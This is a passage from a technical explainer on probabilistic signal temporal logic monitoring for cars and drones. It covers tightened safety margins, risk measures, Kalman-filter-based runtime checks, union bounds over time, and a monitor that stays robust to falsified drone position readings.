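Ma and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, each with a target probability of 0.9999. In one, a point mass had to avoid an obstacle, reach a goal area and stay there for ten time steps. In the other, a wheeled robot had to avoid an obstacle and pass through one goal area before entering another. The researchers used CORA, a tool that computes all the states a system can reach, to confirm that the noise-free system satisfied the tightened formula in both cases. They also simulated 100,000 random trajectories of each system, and all of them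 satisfied the original formula. If the failure probability had been exactly one in 10,000, about ten trajectories of each system would have failed, so the guarantee seems somewhat conservative. For the wheeled robot, however, they estimated L by sampling. The theorem assumes a true upper limit, and a sample can miss the states where L is largest.

The union bound requires a larger margin as time steps get shorter. With 1,000 readings instead of ten, the car's margin rises from 3.09 to 4.26 standard deviations, and in continuous time the sum has infinitely many terms. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a radius that covers the whole continuous trajectory and does not depend on the time step. The paper combines this radius with a controller that continually steers the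 system back towards its planned path. Without such a controller, deviations accumulate and the radius soon becomes too large.

Their experiments also show that a trajectory that satisfies the formula without noise can offer little assurance once noise is present. The researchers planned a path for each of four simulated systems and ran it 10,000 times with noise. Two comparisons omitted the tightening. In one, the same kind of controller followed a planned path that satisfied the formula. The other replanned from the current state at every step.

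| Simulated system | Runs satisfying the formula, no tightening | New plan at every step, no tightening | Tightened formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.2% | 21.8% | 100% |
| Car | 2.6% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 34.6% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 50.0% | 77.6% | 100% |

The untightened plans probably did so badly because the planner minimised control effort, which favours paths that barely clear an obstacle or barely enter a goal area. A deterministic monitor would have approved all of these plans. A four-legged robot using the tightened method completed its task in all 50 trials, but at 95% confidence this shows only that its success probability is above about 0.94.

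So a deterministic check can enforce a probability threshold, provided that someone has worked out a valid margin from a model of the noise. Passing the check guarantees that the car meets the requirement, but failing it doesn't show that the car violates it. For example, if the estimated gap in dry weather is 6.3 metres at one of the ten readings and above 20 metres at the other nine, the tightened check fails because 6.3 is less than 6.55. Yet the car meets the requirement, because the true gap at that one reading is safe with probability 0.995 and the other nine carry almost no risk. A monitor that reports failed checks as violations will therefore raise false alarms.

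### When no fixed margin works

A margin is valid only for the noise level that the engineer assumed. If the car keeps its dry-weather limit of 6.16 metres in the rain, a gap that just passes is safe with a probability of only 0.72. If it always uses the rain limit of 9.65 metres, it raises an alarm in dry weather at an estimated gap of 9 metres, which is eight standard deviations above the real limit. Changing the margin with the weather would require a current estimate of σ for every reading. The monitor would then be tracking a predictive distribution, and its "deterministic" check would be a probability calculation expressed in metres.

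Baird and colleagues use variation in the noise to decide when better measurements are worth taking. Their monitor receives an interval for the signal at each moment and returns an interval for the robustness. If the robustness interval contains zero, the monitor can't determine whether the requirement is satisfied, and the method identifies the moments at which a narrower signal interval would resolve this. In a simulation, an underwater vehicle used the method to decide when to surface for a GPS position.

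They also warn about building the intervals one moment at a time. In their example, a robot's position stays within its intervals with near certainty except during three steps in a narrow corridor, where the only intervals narrow enough to fit have a 50% chance of containing the position. If the errors are independent, the probability that every interval contains the position is about 0.5³, or 0.125. This is a lower bound on the probability that the verdict is right, and it is too weak to be useful.

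The margin also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann et al., 2022) assumes that only the mean and variance are known. The margin must then be √((1 − η)/η) standard deviations to guarantee a probability of 1 − η for every distribution with that mean and variance. For a probability of 0.99, this is 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian. The car would need an estimated gap of almost 10 metres in dry weather and almost 25 metres in rain.

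The larger margin is warranted when the error distribution is unknown. A radar that underestimates the gap by 5 centimetres in 99% of readings and overestimates it by 5 metres in the remaining 1% has a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.5 metres, the same as the Gaussian radar in dry weather. With the 2.33 margin, the true gap can be only about 1.2 metres when the estimate is 6.16 metres. This sensor only just meets a threshold of 0.99, and would fail the requirement if the large errors became slightly more frequent. At a threshold of 0.999, the margin is 3.09 standard deviations for Gaussian noise and 31.6 for an unknown distribution, so the extra margin needed for an unknown distribution grows as the requirement becomes stricter.

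Some margins are too large to use. In the 2025 experiment with the wheeled robot, Ma and colleagues also computed r by an older method that adds up a worst-case deviation for each step, which gave 6.91 instead of 0.63. The goal areas had radii of only 0.7 and 0.75, so subtracting the larger margin eliminated them, and the enlarged obstacle covered the places where they had been. The verification failed, although the robot had met the requirement in all 100,000 simulated runs. A car that has to keep a 25-metre gap in dense traffic has a similar problem, because other drivers will move into the gap.

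### How bad the violations are

Replacing robustness with a probability also loses information. We cannot tell from a satisfaction probability of 0.95 whether the other 5% of futures miss the limit by a few centimetres or end in a collision. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues noticed this in the Schlögl system, where the distribution of robustness has two peaks, one for each level at which the reactions settle. A system that stayed near 300 molecules could satisfy the formula equally often, but its successful and failed runs would hardly differ.

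Risk measures restore this information by summarising the distribution of robustness in one number. Three are common in this literature:

- **Expected value** is the average over all futures.
- **Value at risk** at level β is a quantile: the robustness that a fraction 1 − β of futures reach or exceed.
- **Conditional value at risk** at level β is the average robustness over the worst fraction β of futures.

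Papers on risk usually reverse the sign of robustness before applying these measures, so that larger numbers are worse. The example below keeps the original sign, so positive numbers mean the car is safe. It has two cars, each with 100 equally likely futures.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness in 95 futures (m) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Robustness in the other 5 (m) | −0.2 | −5 |
| Satisfaction probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
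| Expected robustness (m) | 1.89 | 2.13 |
| Value at risk, 10% level (m) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Conditional value at risk, 10% level (m) | 0.9 | −1.25 |

With a limit of 5 metres, a robustness of −5 means that the gap has closed and the cars have collided. Yet car B has the better expected value and value at risk, and the satisfaction probabilities are equal. Only conditional value at risk ranks car B as worse. The ten worst futures of car A are five at −0.2 and five at 2, which average 0.9, while those of car B are five at −5 and five at 2.5, which average −1.25. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) uses a similar comparison, between two systems with positive values at risk, to argue for conditional value at risk in verification.

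Value at risk is closely related to the thresholds in PrSTL, because requiring it to be at least zero at the 1% level is the same as requiring the formula to hold with probability at least 0.99. Its size also measures the safety margin. If it is 0.4 metres, the car would still meet the requirement with a limit of 5.4 metres. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) gives a method for estimating value at risk from data, and *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) defines both value at risk and conditional value at risk for a complete STL formula.

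In their 2020 paper, Safaoui and colleagues object to value at risk because it can assign a combination of losses a higher risk than the sum of the separate risks. Suppose that late braking and a radar dropout each reduce the gap by 3 metres with probability 0.04, independently. At the 5% level, the value at risk of each loss is zero, because each is rarer than 5%. But the chance of losing at least 3 metres is 7.8%, so the value at risk of the total loss is 3 metres. The conditional value at risk is 2.4 metres for each loss and 3.1 metres for the total, which is less than the sum of 4.8. An engineer who assesses hazards separately and adds the results therefore gets a cautious total with conditional value at risk, but may wrongly get zero with value at risk.

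Conditional value at risk, however, is harder to estimate. At the 1% level, 1,000 simulated trajectories leave only ten to average, and a single extreme one can change the result considerably. The estimate also depends on how severe the rarest outcomes are in the model, and engineers usually have the least data on those.

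## A drone near a no-fly zone: a probability at each instant

A delivery drone flies along the edge of a no-fly zone, and its estimated GPS position is just outside the boundary. *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Tiger and Heintz, 2020) gives an illustration in which such a drone has a 10% chance of being inside the zone if its position is somewhat uncertain, and a 40% chance if the estimated position is the same but more uncertain.

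A monitor with a predictive distribution can calculate this chance at every reading. The simplest way to use it is to replace each inequality in the formula with a probability threshold on that inequality and leave the rest of STL unchanged. If b is the drone's distance from the boundary, negative inside the zone, the requirement becomes

G[0,10] ( P(b > 0) ≥ 0.99 )

In the drone's requirement, the probability operator is inside "always", so the monitor checks the probability against the threshold separately at each instant, and "always" combines the verdicts. In the car's safe-distance requirement, P≥0.99 [ G[0,10] (d ≥ d_min) ], the operator is outside "always", so the threshold applies to the whole ten-second trajectory.

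### The threshold in the atom

An atom is the smallest part of an STL formula, a single inequality. Sadigh and Kapoor, in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, the 2016 version of their work, define the atoms of PrSTL as

P(λ(x) < 0) > 1 − ε

where x is the state of the system and 1 − ε is the threshold. The function λ is negative when the condition holds, so for the drone it would be −b. It contains random quantities, such as the unknown position of an obstacle, whose distribution changes as sensor data arrive. An atom can therefore become true or false while the drone hovers in one place.

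Sadigh and Kapoor work out the case in which λ is a weighted sum of the state variables and the weights are Gaussian. λ is then also Gaussian, with some mean m and standard deviation s, and the atom is true exactly when

m + z·s < 0, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

This is the adjusted safety margin from the car-in-the-rain example, except that the program recalculates it whenever the distribution changes. For a threshold of 0.95, z is 1.645.

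The 2016 version restricts ε to values between 0 and 0.5, which keeps z from becoming negative. The condition is then convex, so optimisation software can find the best solution efficiently. Sadigh and Kapoor needed convexity because they designed PrSTL for control, where their program searches for control inputs that make the formula true and minimise an objective function. A monitor only has to evaluate the formula for whatever the system does, which is easier.

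In one of their simulations, a quadrotor had to fly below a ceiling whose position it could only infer from nearby sensor points. The formula required it to stay in the safe region with probability above 0.95 at every moment. The first planned path satisfied the formula under the distribution available at the time, but it went through the real ceiling because the early estimate of the ceiling's position was wrong. The program replanned at every step as data came in, and the quadrotor reached its goal without a collision. A monitor using the early estimate would have accepted the first path, even though following it would have caused a crash.

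In another simulation, a car had to turn right at a junction as a second car approached. When the program treated the second car's speed as exact, the first car turned ahead of it. When the speed had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the threshold was 0.8, the first car waited. Each optimisation took less than two seconds on a laptop, but the simulated quadrotor needed a new command every 0.03 seconds.

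### What "not" means

Negating an atom in PrSTL reverses the inequality inside the probability and keeps the threshold, so the negation of "outside the zone with probability above 0.95" is "inside the zone with probability above 0.95". If the drone has a 60% chance of being outside, both statements are false. They cannot both be true, because two opposite events cannot each have a probability above one half.

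*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) uses ordinary negation instead. Its stochastic signal temporal logic (StSTL) has nearly the same atoms, but "not" means that the probability does not reach the threshold.

| Probability of being outside | "Outside", threshold 0.95 | "Not outside" in PrSTL | "Not outside" in StSTL |
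|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | true | false | false |
| 0.60 | false | false | true |
| 0.02 | false | true | true |

Suppose the drone must turn back whenever it is not outside the zone. With StSTL's negation, this rule applies as soon as the monitor can no longer confirm that the drone is outside. With PrSTL's negation, it applies only once the drone is almost certainly inside, which is too late for a safety rule.

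Li and colleagues object that in PrSTL a statement and its negation can both be true. They are right about the 2015 version, in which Sadigh and Kapoor let ε take any value from 0 to 1. At a probability threshold of 0.3, a drone with a 60% chance of being outside is both "outside" and "not outside". The 2016 limit on ε removed this possibility.

Li and colleagues use StSTL for design rather than monitoring. They specify how a component, such as part of an aircraft's power supply, must behave when its surroundings meet stated assumptions. They keep probability out of the temporal operators so that the requirements can be translated into constraints that standard optimisation software can handle.

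### From a reading to a verdict

Tiger and Heintz designed their logic, ProbSTL, for use while a robot operates. Their main example is a drone that must stay more than 3 metres above the ground to avoid hitting people. In one situation, the statement "altitude > 3" is true, but "Pr(altitude > 3) ≥ 0.99" is false because the probability is 0.90.

The monitor gets such a probability from a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a motion model with noisy readings. The filter represents the altitude as a Gaussian distribution and updates its mean and variance at each reading. The example below uses numbers invented to produce a probability of 0.90. It assumes one reading per second and a simple model in which the drone tends to keep its altitude.

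1. **Prediction.** One second ago, the estimate was 3.6 metres with a variance of 0.16. The drone may have risen or sunk since then, so the filter adds 0.09, which makes the variance 0.25.
2. **Correction.** The sensor now reads 3.3 metres, and its error also has a variance of 0.25. The filter moves the estimate towards the reading by the fraction 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or one half. The new estimate is 3.45 metres, with a variance of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.354 metres.
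3. **Probability.** The chance that the altitude is above 3 metres is Φ((3.45 − 3)/0.354), or 0.90.
4. **Verdict.** Since 0.90 is less than 0.99, the atom is false. At this level of uncertainty, it would become true at an estimated altitude of 3.82 metres.

The monitor then combines the verdicts over time by progression, which rewrites the formula after each reading so that only the part still to be checked remains. "Always p" becomes "p now, and always p from the next reading on". "Eventually p" becomes "p now, or eventually p from the next reading on", with the elapsed time subtracted from the window.

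Let p stand for Pr(altitude > 3) ≥ 0.99, and suppose that the drone must meet this condition within two seconds, written F[0,2] p.

| Time (s) | Pr(altitude > 3) | p | Formula to check from the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | false | F[0,1] p |
| 1 | 0.97 | false | F[0,0] p |
| 2 | 0.995 | true | none: the requirement is true |

If the last probability had been below 0.99, the requirement would have been false because no time would have remained to meet it. Until then, the unfinished formula serves as the verdict "unknown".

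Tiger and Heintz prove that the original formula is true at one reading exactly when the rewritten formula is true at the next. The monitor can therefore discard old readings, unless the formula explicitly refers to them, and can run for as long as the drone flies. One rewriting step takes time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the time needed to calculate the probabilities. The formula can grow exponentially, although Tiger and Heintz cite earlier work in which this caused no trouble in typical applications. The proof covers only the rewriting, so the verdict can still be wrong if the filter supplies a wrong probability.

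### Predictions and the gaps between readings

An alarm at the moment when the drone is too low may come too late. ProbSTL formulas can therefore refer to predictions. The term altitude₂|₀ is the altitude two seconds from now, as predicted from the data available now, and the requirement can be

G ( Pr(altitude₂|₀ > 3) ≥ 0.99 )

The Kalman filter makes such a prediction by repeating its first step without a correction. In the worked example, the variance grows from 0.125 to 0.305 in two seconds, and the probability of being above 3 metres falls from 0.90 to 0.79. To meet the 0.99 threshold two seconds ahead, the drone would need an estimated altitude of 4.28 metres instead of 3.82. If the monitor warns earlier, the drone must therefore fly higher or there will be more false alarms.

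Predictions also help with events that fall between readings. Tiger and Heintz prove that a monitor can reliably detect a violation only if it lasts at least as long as the largest gap between readings. In their example, the sensor takes one reading per second and misses the drone's dip below 3 metres from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. A second violation, from 2.3 to 3.8 seconds, is longer than the gap, so at least one reading must fall within it. Even then, the alarm can come up to one gap plus the computation time after the violation begins.

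To catch shorter dips, the monitor can estimate the altitude between readings. At each reading, Tiger and Heintz run four tests instead of one, three of them at points between that reading and the previous one. The estimates are most uncertain halfway between readings, so the probability of being safe is lowest there. The alarm now covers the dip that the original monitor missed, but also moments when the drone was high enough. Testing four points ahead of the latest reading also works, but causes still more false alarms because the uncertainty keeps growing. Either method quadruples the computation needed for the probabilities.

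The proof that this catches shorter violations assumes that the predictive distribution never overstates the probability that the drone is safe. Taken literally, no Gaussian can meet this condition. During a violation, the true altitude is below 3 metres, so the correct probability of being above 3 metres is zero, and a Gaussian always gives slightly more. The proof actually relies on the calculated probability falling to the threshold or lower whenever the drone is too low, and even an accurate filter does not ensure this. If the filter gives a probability of 0.96 and its uncertainty estimate is correct, the drone is too low in 4% of such cases, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.95 misses all of them.

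### The altitude experiment

Tiger and Heintz compared four versions of the altitude rule in a simulation. The altitude rose and fell in a five-second cycle, and the sensor took ten readings a second for 300 seconds. The standard deviation of the sensor's error varied between 0.01 and 0.4 metres in a three-second cycle, as it might when buildings intermittently block GPS signals. The table gives the share of unsafe moments at which each rule raised an alarm, and the share of safe moments at which it raised a false one.

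| Rule | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading above 3 m | 68.3% | 7.4% |
| Kalman estimate above 3 m | 86.7% | 6.5% |
| Kalman estimate above 3.784 m | 100% | 65.6% |
| Pr(altitude > 3) > 0.95 | 99.9% | 18.7% |

The published rates correspond to 675 unsafe and 2,325 safe moments. The first rule missed 214 violations, the second missed 90 and the probabilistic rule missed one. The rule with a fixed margin missed none, but it raised 1,525 false alarms, compared with 434 for the probabilistic rule. (The printed formula for the altitude, a wave between 2.7 and 3.7 metres, does not fit these counts. More than a third of the moments would then have been unsafe, instead of 22.5%.)

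The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed margin, which was set at 0.784 metres, or 1.96 times the largest standard deviation of 0.4. That multiple leaves 2.5% of a Gaussian distribution on each side, but only altitudes that are too low matter here, so a 95% threshold requires a multiple of only 1.645. The resulting margin of 0.66 metres would have caused fewer false alarms. The probabilistic rule also benefited because the filter was given the exact noise level at every reading, which may not be available on a real drone. The experiment still supports a margin that changes with the noise, though the benefit may be smaller than the table suggests.

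### Five flights near a boundary

The second experiment used a detailed simulator of a commercial drone, the DJI M100, with 50 readings a second. The drone had to stay inside a permitted rectangle with probability above 0.95. One rule applied this threshold to the current position and another to the position predicted one second ahead. A third allowed the drone to leave if it returned within four seconds. The strictest rule also required that, once the drone had been outside for two seconds, the predictions show it returning.

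The drone made five flights: a slow approach to the boundary, a fast approach, a flight far beyond it, a short excursion with an immediate return, and an excursion with a long turn and a sudden, fast return. The strictest rule accepted the immediate return but not the late one. Tiger and Heintz argue that this distinction is useful around other aircraft, which need to recognise early that the drone will come back.

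On the fast approach, the predictive rule raised a false alarm, as the drone stopped 1.5 metres short of the boundary. The filter assumed a nearly constant speed, so it did not predict the braking. The sensor noise had a standard deviation of only a tenth of a millimetre, so the error came from the motion model. The same model could make the rule miss a real danger if a drone suddenly accelerated towards the boundary.

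Tiger and Heintz therefore added a rule that monitors the predictions themselves. It requires the current position to lie, with probability at least 0.95, within the 95% interval predicted one second earlier. The fast approach and the late return both violated it. A violation can mean that the filter underestimates the uncertainty, that the controller permits manoeuvres outside the filter's assumptions, or that something external, such as wind, is pushing the drone. The rule cannot distinguish these causes, and it detects a bad prediction only one second after the prediction was made. Even a perfectly accurate filter would violate it regularly, since 5% of positions on each axis should fall outside a 95% interval. To satisfy the rule all the time, the filter must overestimate its uncertainty, which leads to more false alarms from the other rules.

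### A hundred instants at 0.99

Suppose the monitor predicts the drone's position at 100 instants over the next ten seconds, and the probability of being outside the no-fly zone is 0.99 at each of them. The per-instant requirement holds, but the probability that the drone stays outside at all 100 instants could be anything from 0 to 0.99, depending on how the failures overlap.

- It is 0.99 if they always coincide. For example, a GPS error that lasts the full ten seconds might put the drone inside the zone at all 100 instants on one flight in a hundred, and at none on the others.
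- It is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, if the instants are independent.
- It is 0 if every flight has exactly one failure, equally likely at any of the 100 instants. The drone then enters the zone on every flight.

The per-instant threshold guarantees only that a flight has, on average, no more than one unsafe instant. This may be enough for some requirements. Li and colleagues give the example of a building whose temperature should be comfortable with a probability above 80% at any time of day. A few uncomfortable minutes there do little harm, but a single intrusion into a no-fly zone may break the law.

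Assuming independence does not solve the problem. If the monitor checked 1,000 instants in the same ten seconds, the product would fall from 0.37 to 0.00004, although the flight would be no more dangerous. A drone barely moves in a hundredth of a second, so if it is inside the zone at one instant, it is almost certainly inside at the next.

Sadigh and Kapoor's PrSTL accepts this flight. Yoo and Belta's PrSTL rejects it, because it applies the threshold to the whole formula and multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.37. In *Stochastic Robustness Interval for Motion Planning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Ilyes, Ho and Lahijanian (2022) do not assume independence when they combine two conditions with "and". If the conditions have probabilities p and q, the result is an interval from p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. Applied to all 100 instants, this rule would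 give the correct range of 0 to 0.99. For "always", however, they use the lowest probability in the window as both ends of the interval, which gives exactly 0.99. They prove that a score of 1 means the formula is almost certain to hold, but a score of 0.99 is not a satisfaction probability.

Per-instant thresholds are too strict for "eventually" and "or", instead of too lenient. If the steps are independent, Yoo and Belta's search drone detects its target at least once in the first four steps with probability 0.988, yet the detection probability at each step is below a threshold of 0.95. The collision rule in Sadigh and Kapoor's junction example has the same weakness. It requires a sufficient distance in at least one of four directions, with a separate probability threshold of 0.8 for each. If the other car is equally likely to be 20 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, a collision is impossible,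 but the rule fails because the probability of sufficient distance in any given direction is at most 0.5.

Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026) still use per-instant thresholds in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*. They apply them to drones that fly near no-fly zones and whose position readings an attacker may have falsified. Their guarantee covers the accuracy of the risk calculated at each instant, and they state that it does not extend to intrusions over a whole trajectory.

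### The union bound

The union bound used for the car's ten-reading window can also guarantee the drone's whole trajectory, regardless of how failures at different instants overlap. For a 0.99 guarantee over 100 instants, the failure probabilities can add up to at most 0.01 under this bound. Splitting that total equally raises the per-instant threshold to 0.9999. For a Gaussian distribution, this increases the margin from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations, so the drone in the altitude example would need to fly at 4.32 metres instead of 3.82.

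The more the failures at different instants overlap, the more of this margin is unnecessary. If the instants are independent, the probability of a safe flight is 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99005, so almost none of the margin is unnecessary. If the failures always coincide, the probability is 0.9999, and the drone takes only a hundredth of the permitted risk.

The shares of the risk need not be equal. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides the risk evenly over the time steps, whereas *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) requires only that the shares add up to no more than the total. If the drone is close to the zone at only five of the 100 instants, we can assign 0.0019 to each of those five and divide the remaining 0.0005 among the other 95. The margin near the zone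 then falls to 2.9 standard deviations. At the other instants it is 4.4, which the drone can easily keep because it is far from the zone.

For longer formulas, *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* works down through the formula and splits the permitted risk equally between the two sides of each "and". *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* notes that an equal split can be very conservative and introduces adjustable weights, which help if the engineer already knows that some conditions are riskier than others.

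These methods are all for design or control, where a program must choose the shares before it knows the final trajectory. A monitor already has the 100 failure probabilities, so it can simply add them up and check whether the total is at most 0.01. No choice of shares can do better, because suitable shares exist exactly when the total is within the limit.

The sum can still be far too high, since it is the average number of unsafe instants and not the probability of an unsafe flight. Suppose the drone enters the zone on one flight in 200 and stays there for 20 instants. The probability of an intrusion is 0.005, which meets the requirement, but the sum is 0.1, ten times the limit. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) identifies the same problem in control, where a method based on the union bound penalises every unsafe step although the requirement counts an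 unsafe trajectory only once. Checking more often makes this worse. If the monitor adds three estimates between each pair of readings to catch short dips, the sum becomes about four times as large, although the chance of an intrusion hardly changes.

To count each trajectory once, the monitor needs the joint distribution of the positions, which includes how they depend on each other. ProbSTL's grammar would allow an event that covers several predicted times, but Tiger and Heintz define only events that concern a single moment. Quansah and Bonnah's monitor uses statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from sampled trajectories.

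## A quadrotor whose position readings may be falsified

A drone approaches a no-fly zone without permission, and a ground station tracks it with its own sensors. If an attacker falsifies one sensor's readings, for instance by shifting them slightly away from the zone, the monitor's predictive distribution is centred in the wrong place and the calculated risk is too low. To account for this, the monitor Yan and colleagues presented in November 2026 uses a set of distributions, one for each falsification that is still possible, and reports the highest risk.

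In this set-up, the station has two position sensors. The vulnerable sensor takes a reading every 0.2 seconds, and its random error has a standard deviation of 6 millimetres. An attacker may add an unknown shift, or bias, of up to 18 millimetres to its readings. The attacker cannot tamper with the trusted sensor, but it takes only one reading a second and has twice the random error. The distances are small because the test arena is only 2 metres wide.

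A Kalman filter predicts the drone's position from the trusted readings alone. The monitor uses each vulnerable reading only once, to assess the current risk, so a false reading cannot distort later predictions.

### The consistency test

The monitor first checks whether the new reading agrees with the prediction. The difference between them is called the residual, or innovation. The monitor divides the squared residual by the variance expected from prediction and sensor errors. If the model is correct and the bias is zero, the result follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. The monitor raises an integrity alarm when the result exceeds a limit that only 1% of unfalsified readings would exceed.

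This simplified example uses only the drone's distance from the zone. Suppose the filter predicts a position 6 millimetres outside the boundary, with a standard deviation of 8 millimetres. The sensor's error has a standard deviation of 6 millimetres, so the residual should have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²), or 10 millimetres. If the vulnerable sensor places the drone 18 millimetres outside, the residual is 12 millimetres and the test value is 12²/10², or 1.44. This is below the limit of 6.63, so there is no alarm.

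Yet the largest possible bias, 18 millimetres, fits this reading better than no bias. If the attacker added that much, the unfalsified reading would have been exactly on the boundary, with a residual of only −6 millimetres. In this example, a reading with the full bias passes the test 78% of the time.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends the test for rejecting gross outliers. For an error that resembles a bias, it suggests adding the bias to the quantities the filter estimates. That suits a faulty sensor with a steady offset, but an attacker can change the bias at every reading.

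Biased readings can also make the test useless. Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026), in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, simulated a tracker that locates drones by the reflections of mobile-phone signals. The test value averaged 0.55 instead of the expected 3, so the residuals were smaller than predicted, even though the range measurements were off by about 8 metres throughout. A second test, which compares the estimate with the true position, averaged 23.29 instead of 4. Readings with the same bias agree with each other, so the filter's stated uncertainty shrank while the error remained. Gurung and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to an overly simple motion model.

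### The highest risk over the possible biases

Whether or not there is an alarm, Yan's monitor keeps every bias that meets two conditions:

- The bias is within the physical limit, here −18 to 18 millimetres.
- The residual that remains after subtracting the bias is plausible, meaning no larger than 99.5% of honest residuals would be. In the example, this allows biases from −16.1 to 40.1 millimetres.

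Biases from −16.1 to 18 millimetres meet both conditions. For each bias, the monitor subtracts it from the reading and applies the usual Kalman correction, which here moves the estimate by 0.64 of the remaining residual. The corrected position has a standard deviation of 4.8 millimetres for every bias, so only its mean changes.

| Calculation | Assumed bias (mm) | Estimated distance outside the zone (mm) | Probability of being inside |
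|---|---|---|---|
| Reading taken as honest | 0 | 13.7 | 0.002 |
| Worst bias that meets both conditions | 18 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| Worst bias without the physical limit | 40.1 | −12.0 | 0.99 |
| Trusted prediction only | none | 6.0 | 0.23 |

The monitor reports 0.33. The third row shows why it needs the physical limit. Without the limit, the worst bias always leaves a residual of −28.1 millimetres, so the monitor would report 0.99 whatever the vulnerable sensor read, and ignoring that sensor would work better.

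If no permitted bias can explain a reading, the monitor reports a risk of 1 as a precaution. This does not mean that the drone has entered the zone.

In two dimensions, the largest bias is not always the worst, because a zone can have any shape. The monitor divides the set of possible biases into small cells. For each cell, it enlarges the zone by the furthest the estimated position can shift within that cell. It then draws several thousand random positions and counts how many fall inside the enlarged zone. It adds an allowance for sampling error and reports the highest result across all cells. Both the enlargement and the allowance can only raise the reported risk.

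### Patterns and warnings

The monitor now has one risk value for every reading. Yan and colleagues call a risk low if it is below 0.05, medium if it is above 0.25 and high if it is above 0.65. The monitor uses PrSTL formulas to check the sequence of values for risks that occur in a particular order, persist or recur.

| Warning level | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | low risk, then medium |
| 2 | medium risk that persists or recurs |
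| 3 | medium risk, then high, with or without low risk first |
| 4 | high risk that persists or recurs |

With T as a number of readings, the formula for recurring high risk is

F[0,T] ( risk > 0.65 ∧ F[1,T] (risk > 0.65) )

The monitor reports the highest risk level that applies, with the pattern, the length of the window and a margin in units of probability. In one test sequence, the risk started at 0.02, a margin of 0.03 below the low-risk limit of 0.05, and later became medium.

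The formula for recurring risk does not require the risk to drop between high values, so two high values in a row satisfy it. Any persistent risk therefore also counts as recurring, and the formulas for persistence never raise the warning level.

A bigger problem is that level 4 warnings come late. The monitor evaluates all patterns from the same starting moment, and the longest needs 37 values, which span 7.2 seconds. Recurring high risk can only lie in the first half of that span, so the warning comes at least 3.6 seconds after the second high value. The monitor can avoid this delay by filling the rest of the window with predicted risks, but these predictions also depend on the motion model.

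### What the guarantee covers

At any one instant, given the trusted readings so far, the probability is at most 0.01 that the reported risk is lower than the intrusion probability that someone who knew the bias would calculate from the same data. Half of the 0.01 covers the chance that the true bias is outside the set, and the other half covers errors in the numerical calculation.

For several instants chosen in advance, the 0.005 allowance for a missed bias is counted once per instant. With 150 instants, the upper bound on the probability of at least one underestimate is 150 × 0.005 + 0.005, or 0.755, which gives little assurance. To keep the total at 0.01, the monitor would have to reduce the allowance to about 0.00003 per instant. In two dimensions, this makes the range of plausible residuals about 40% wider, which can raise the reported risks.

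The guarantee limits the risk at each instant but not the probability that the drone enters the zone at some point during the flight, which can be far higher. Because the reported risk is an upper bound, a value below 0.05 supports the conclusion that the true risk is low, but a value above 0.65 does not show that the true risk is high.

The guarantee also applies before the result of the consistency test is known. If an operator looks only at readings that passed, the chance that the set misses the true bias can rise from 0.005 to as much as 0.005 divided by the probability of passing. This upper limit is 0.0064 for the 18-millimetre bias in the example, and would be 0.1 for a bias that passes only 5% of the time.

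*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) describes a related effect in filters that use only readings that pass the test. Because the test removes the largest residuals, the remaining ones look too small even if the model is perfect. With two-dimensional readings and a test that rejects 1% of valid readings, the average test value falls from 2 to 1.91. A program that interprets this drop as lower noise will tighten the test and reject more valid readings.

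### Flights and simulations

Yan and colleagues ran the monitor during flights of a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, while overhead motion-capture cameras tracked it. They added the biases to the vulnerable channel themselves. They give no error rates for these flights, so the flights show that the monitor can run on real tracking data but not how accurate it is. All the figures below come from simulations.

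The main comparison used 1,000 paired simulations across 100 conditions, which combined five sizes of bias, five noise levels for the trusted sensor and four patterns of attack. The table gives the share of assessments during attacks in which each method underestimated the risk.

| Method | Risk underestimated |
|---|---|
| Highest risk over all possible biases | 0.03% |
| Reading taken as honest; trusted prediction after an alarm | 28.0% |
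| Large residuals scaled down | 28.2% |
| Reading taken as honest; highest risk after an alarm | 27.3% |

The last method uses the same worst-case calculation as the first, but only after an alarm, and this hardly helps. When there was no alarm, it underestimated the risk in 28.1% of assessments, compared with 0.0055% for the full method. Most of the dangerous readings had evidently passed the test.

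These percentages count underestimates of any size. In a separate set of simulations with eight no-fly zones, the researchers also counted underestimates of more than one percentage point. The full method had none, and the other two methods that treat readings as genuine until an alarm had about 2.2% each. The full method's practical advantage is therefore much smaller than the 28% figure suggests.

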